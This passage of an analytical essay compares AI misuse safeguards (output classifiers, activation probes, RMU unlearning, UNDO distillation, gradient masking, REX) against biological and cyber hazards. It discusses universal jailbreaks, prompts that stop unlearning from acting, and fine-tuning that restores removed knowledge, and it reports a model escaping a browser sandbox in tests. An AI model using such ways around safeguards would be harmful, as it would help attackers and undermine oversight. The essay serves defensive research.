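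The idea also has support outside the companies. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which recommends tiers of access based on how risky a tool is, along with criteria for deciding who counts as a legitimate user. The framework is for specialized biological tools, not chatbots, but checking a scientist's identity and purpose is much the same task for both.

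Classifiers make such exceptions easier to manage. Anthropic can relax the biology rules for a vaccine researcher and leave the other safeguards in place. To do the same with suppression, a provider could keep a separate version of the model for every combination of suppressed subjects. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, it would have eight versions to store, test and update. The provider could instead put the suppression for each subject into an adapter, like those used in fine-tuning, and attach only the ones that apply to a given account. It would still have to test the combinations, because adapters that work separately might interfere with each other.

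Classifiers can also allow some requests within a subject and block others, so a vetted virologist could discuss how a virus evades the immune system but not get help with releasing one. Under Li and colleagues' proposal, a virologist who gets the original model has access to all its knowledge of the subject, so a stolen account or a mistake in vetting could do more damage. A provider that used unlearning for the public version would therefore still want classifiers on the expert one.

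Separate weights are safer in one respect. A wrong setting, like the one that turned off Anthropic's classifiers for contractors, would not undo the suppression. Adapters would lack most of this advantage because a single setting could detach them.

### Whether good classifiers make suppression redundant

The discussion of Wei's statement also produced an argument against filtering that applies to suppression too:

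1. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still look it up with search tools and reason about what it finds.
2. To prevent this, the provider needs a safeguard that works while the model is in use, such as a classifier that monitors the conversation.
3. If the classifier is good enough to stop the model from using dangerous knowledge it has looked up, it will also stop the model from giving the same knowledge from memory.
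4. The provider then has no need to change what the model knows.

The first step is weaker against suppression than against filtering because a suppressed model may not understand the information it finds, as often happened with the small models that used circuit breaking.

A classifier could be very good at catching misuse through search and still miss some dangerous answers that the model gives from memory. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the classifier can recognize a dangerous paper if the model looks one up. When the model answers from memory, the classifier has to judge from the prompt, the answer and perhaps the activations.

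A perfect output classifier would make suppression redundant, but Anthropic does not think its own classifiers are good enough for its next models, and every system the UK institute tested had a universal jailbreak. As long as a classifier misses some dangerous exchanges, adding suppression helps if it fails on different ones.

Anthropic's system shows that such a second layer is possible. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, although all had trained on similar data. Pairing the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two separate classifiers, and used less compute. Presumably the activations contain signs of harm that are hard to see in the text.

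RMU also works on activations, so it too might catch what a text classifier misses. But a provider that uses a probe probably has some of this benefit already. Łucki and colleagues defeated RMU with text that kept the model from detecting a hazardous subject, and similar text might mislead a probe, in which case both safeguards would fail on the same prompts.

Unlearning would change the activations the probe takes as input, so the provider would have to retrain the probe on the unlearned model. The retrained probe might detect hazardous text better, because RMU pushes the activations for such text in one fixed direction. But if the probe relied on that direction, it would also miss any prompt that kept RMU from acting.

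Adding another classifier would mainly make jailbreaks harder to find, while suppression would also reduce what an attacker gains from a successful one. Both effects are relevant to the common scale for jailbreak severity that Anthropic and several partners are drafting, which is based partly on how hard a jailbreak is to find and how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Reducing the gain matters more now that attackers can get past classifiers without making the model much less capable, because without suppression they would get nearly its best answers.

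No published study appears to have measured unlearning and output classifiers together on the same model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* treats unlearning as one layer of a defence, but its evidence concerns unlearning alone. The missing figure is how often suppression would spoil a dangerous exchange that the classifiers miss.

A provider with a collection of old jailbreaks could, with little work, make a first estimate of how much suppression adds to a classifier. In the comparison of classifiers, the best probe let through about 1.4% of the 7,000 exchanges, or roughly 100. The provider could send those prompts to an unlearned copy of the model and have the same graders score the answers. If 80 of the answers were useless, suppression would look like a valuable second layer, but if only 10 were, the provider would have little reason to accept the damage to legitimate virology research.

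This test would make suppression look more effective than it is, because the people who wrote the prompts were not trying to defeat it. A second round would need red-teamers who knew which unlearning method the provider had used and had time to adapt to it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* recommends testing unlearning this way even without classifiers. The second round would also need a lot of testing, because a classifier that yields one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts leaves too few failures to study. The researchers might have to weaken the classifier or let the red-teamers start from prompts that already get past it.

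## Cases in which a hazard is found only after training

If a developer discovers a hazard after training, filtering can help only if the developer retrains the model on changed data, which is expensive, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out. Unlearning works on the finished model, so the case for preferring it to filtering is strongest when a hazard is discovered late.

### Two discoveries by developers

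In May 2025, after training Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model might pose a biological hazard. The company had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be safely below ASL-3, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on tasks related to biological weapons, such as acquiring a virus, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model, and could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3.

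Anthropic relied mainly on its classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. It also ran slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations and worked with specialist firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic did not list unlearning among its measures.

A similar case arose in cybersecurity in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached this level. A model can do so by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of the protected area in which a hardened browser runs web pages. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system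 to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It improved refusal training, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers, including some that read activations, and made the model refuse more when an account looked risky. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and that OpenAI acknowledged this would block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI did not mention unlearning when it described these safeguards.

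The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that both models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, although it had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's test on a smaller, weakly defended network only in April, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

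AISI had turned off the Astra models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows how much capability the safeguards have to block, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do.

Both companies had foreseen the general danger. Anthropic had warned when it released Sonnet 3.7 that a model might soon reach the threshold, and OpenAI had treated its models as highly capable in cybersecurity since February 2026. They learned from the tests how large the hazard had become, but they already knew what kind of hazard to look for and could have tried to filter the training data for it. These cases are therefore a weaker argument for unlearning than a hazard that nobody had thought of before training would be.

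### Facts and skills

Unlearning requires a forget set, so it suits hazards that consist of facts. If the hazard is a particular laboratory procedure, the developer can collect the papers that describe it. Barez and colleagues consider unlearning most feasible for specific, identifiable data, such as one person's records, and much less feasible for broad abilities, which a model can rebuild from harmless knowledge. A model trained to unlearn one way to make a dangerous chemical may still produce another that starts from different materials.

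Finding software flaws is mostly a skill. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees the ability to carry out cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Some of the flaws that Astra found were previously unknown, so no forget set could have included them. A model that had unlearned published accounts of attacks would still be able to read code and notice where a program mishandles its input. Fixing bugs takes the same ability, and it is a large part of what customers pay for.

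Experiments with unlearning suggest that cybersecurity is harder to separate from general ability than biology is. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied the unlearning method RMU to three open models with 26 to 35 billion parameters and measured the effect on school maths. Unlearning biology lowered the models' maths scores by 1 to 3 points, while unlearning cybersecurity lowered them by 2 to 9 points. GradDiff, a cruder method, reduced all three models' maths scores to almost zero when they unlearned cybersecurity, but not when they unlearned biology.

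The hazard that Anthropic feared from Opus 4 combines facts and skills. Anthropic expected the danger to come mainly from repeated help over a long project, and it did not intend its safeguards to block commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Planning and troubleshooting are general skills that no forget set can cover. But to help with a virus, the model has to apply them to virology, and a method like RMU disrupts its handling of that subject. Software attacks have no separate subject to disrupt, because they use much the same knowledge of code as ordinary programming.

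Unlearning known attack methods might still slow a model down, because it would have to work out steps that it could otherwise recall. A provider that monitors the model's written reasoning would then have more chances to notice what it was doing. However, this mostly helps the monitoring, and a model as capable as Astra may not need many extra steps.

### A technique recognized a month after release

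In this hypothetical example, a provider releases a model, and a month later biologists realize that a known laboratory technique makes a dangerous virus much easier to produce. The training data included all of the few dozen older papers that describe the technique. The provider keeps the weights private and doesn't sell fine-tuning, but the model has a search tool. The table compares the provider's options. The times for refusal training, testing and retraining are rough guesses.

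| Response | Time needed | Computing cost | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Hours | None | Everything, including all harmless use | Until the model returns |
| Update the classifier | Days to weeks | Small | Answers from memory, search results and pasted text | Until someone finds a new jailbreak |
| Add refusal training | Weeks, with testing | Small compared with pretraining | Requests that the model recognizes as dangerous | Until someone finds a new jailbreak |
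| Unlearn with RMU | Hours to run, weeks to test | Up to about 1,000 updates in the first experiments | The subject, however the user asks, and perhaps pasted text | Until someone finds a suitable prompt, or further training reverses it |
| Retrain on filtered data | Months | A whole pretraining run | Answers from memory only | Survives harmless fine-tuning |

The figure for classifiers is Anthropic's own target for responding to a new jailbreak, which it met with its June 2026 update for Fable 5. One of its methods is to have a language model write many variations of the attack and train a classifier on them. OpenAI's improvement from 59% to 91.5% shows that refusal training can still achieve a lot, but the two figures come from different models, so some of the improvement may have other causes.

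Retraining would be by far the most expensive response. Anthropic considers it prohibitively expensive to train even two frontier models, one with advanced virology knowledge and one without.

How much each response prevents depends on how soon it takes effect as well as how well it works. Suppose people make $r$ dangerous attempts a day, the provider will replace the model after $T$ days, and a response takes effect on day $t$ and stops a share $b$ of the attempts. It then prevents

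$$r\,b\,(T - t)$$

successes, if every attempt would otherwise succeed. The next table uses invented numbers, with one attempt a day for 180 days. The last column assumes that the classifier is also in use and that the two safeguards fail independently.

| Response | Takes effect on day | Share stopped | Successes prevented alone | Extra successes prevented alongside the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
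| Classifier update | 7 | 95% | 164 | – |
| Unlearning | 21 | 80% | 127 | 6.4 |
| Retraining | 120 | 90% | 54 | 2.7 |

In this case, unlearning prevents more than twice as many successful attempts as retraining, both alone and alongside the classifier, even though it stops a smaller share of attempts once in place. The classifier prevents more than either. With only the classifier, about 16 attempts succeed, seven of them in the first week, before the unlearning update is ready. Blocking all virology questions for that week would prevent those seven, slightly more than unlearning would prevent over the rest of the six months. Anthropic's block on biology at the launch of Fable 5 was at least this broad.

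The example also covers only one model, whereas large providers keep several older ones available. A separate classifier can screen all of them, but the provider would have to apply unlearning to each model and test each one. If it skipped the older ones, people could switch to them, as the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's misuse report did when classifiers blocked the stronger models.

If the technique were first published after the model's training, unlearning would have nothing to remove. The model would learn about it only from search results or text a user pasted in. RMU might still make the model bad at using that text, but a classifier that looks for the technique is a more direct solution.

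### Distilling the unlearned model

A developer can make unlearning harder to reverse if it is willing to use more compute. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed why ordinary unlearning is so easy to undo. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost the same outputs, even on Korean text. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean perfectly.

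The researchers trained two models to imitate an English-only model. One had previously known both English and Korean, and the other started from random weights. When all three were fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other imitator learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The two imitators had behaved alike before fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what was left in the weights.

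This suggests that a developer should unlearn the hazard and then distil the result into a fresh model. Training a model from random weights is expensive, however, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO:

1. Suppress the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Make a copy of the suppressed model and damage it by shrinking all its weights and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model until it has recovered at least 95% of that model's performance on the material to keep.

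The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. With $\alpha = 0$ the model is unchanged, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts again from random weights. A higher $\alpha$ makes the knowledge harder to relearn but takes more computing to repair.

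A model treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and UNDO used 60–80% as much compute. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. These results come from removing either Korean or multiplication and division from small models.

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. It made both biology and cybersecurity harder to relearn, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. The team suspects that it trained the damaged copy too little, since it used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. A large developer could train the copy on far more text.

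UNDO doesn't contradict the inherency position. It makes forgetting last by discarding part of the old weights, which ordinary gradient-based unlearning doesn't do.

If the model in the hypothetical example had taken 90 days to pretrain, UNDO at full strength would take roughly 54 to 72 days on the same machines, and the provider would need a classifier in the meantime. UNDO mainly protects against relearning, so it makes more sense if the provider sells fine-tuning or fears theft of the weights.

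Distillation adds much less expense if the provider already planned to do it. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. If they unlearn the hazardous knowledge in the large model first, it should be harder to restore in the small one.

### Confining knowledge to separate weights

A developer can also arrange the training so that risky knowledge collects in weights that it can delete later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of each layer for the risky subject and sorted the training text into three groups:

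- Text that a classifier confidently labels as risky changes only the reserved weights.
- For some of the text labelled harmless, training switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- The remaining text, which may include risky passages that the classifier missed, trains the whole model in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

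Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Fine-tuning it on biology until it matched an ordinary model took 350 steps, compared with 50 for a model unlearned with RMU. A model trained without articles on biology and related subjects also took 350 steps, so the method was as durable as strict filtering. It also preserved more of what the model knew about chemistry, medicine and the environment, but needed 5–6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

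The method also tolerates mistakes in the labels better than filtering does. Once the model starts storing a subject in the reserved weights, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. In a test with Spanish as the forbidden subject, the classifier missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the amount the classifier missed. This percentage was lower for larger models, although the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

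This tolerance is useful when a hazard is discovered late. If the provider in the hypothetical example had reserved weights for virology, those weights would probably hold most of what the model knew about the dangerous technique, even though nobody had labelled those papers as dangerous. The provider could test the model in advance with these weights deleted, release the full version, and switch to the tested version on the day the hazard was discovered. The public would lose access to the model's knowledge of virology, but vetted researchers could keep the full version.

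However, the developer has to choose the subjects before training. It needs to anticipate the kind of hazard, though not the particular technique. Weights reserved for virology won't help if the danger turns out to involve a fungal crop disease. Anthropic and OpenAI had both anticipated the kind of hazard they later found. Reserving weights might have helped Anthropic with Opus 4, but probably not OpenAI with Astra, because finding flaws draws on programming knowledge throughout the model.

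The evidence from large models is limited. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. The researchers also expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when a user supplies the missing facts in the prompt. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects, placing each in its own module that the provider can switch on or off. One such model could approximate several models trained with different filters, at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure that it will.

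Jin and colleagues relaxed the requirement to plan ahead. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that the router chooses unusually often for hazardous text. It then continues training, updating only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on general text. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a little RMU to the remaining model.

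REX lowered the WMDP biology score of Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters, from 83.2% to 32.4%. Further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions raised the score to 42.8%. The same training raised the score of a version unlearned with RMU alone from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, REX did more damage to general ability, lowering the MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2% before the further training, while RMU left it unchanged.

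Two details make the result less impressive. Jin and colleagues reattached the new experts during the further training, so that hazardous knowledge would collect in them, and then deleted them again. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a thief fine-tuned the version without them. On another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The RMU step lowered it to 29.6%, but it rose to 55.0% after the further training. Much of the hazardous knowledge had apparently stayed in the old experts, where RMU could only suppress it.

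A company that sells access through an API could also reattach the experts whenever a customer fine-tunes a copy of the model, then delete them before serving that copy. Customers would never hold a version they could train without the provider's precautions. Nobody seems to have tested this against a customer trying to restore the knowledge. Like unlearning, REX needs a collection of hazardous texts, so it helps more with a late discovery like the laboratory technique than with one like Astra's skill at finding flaws.
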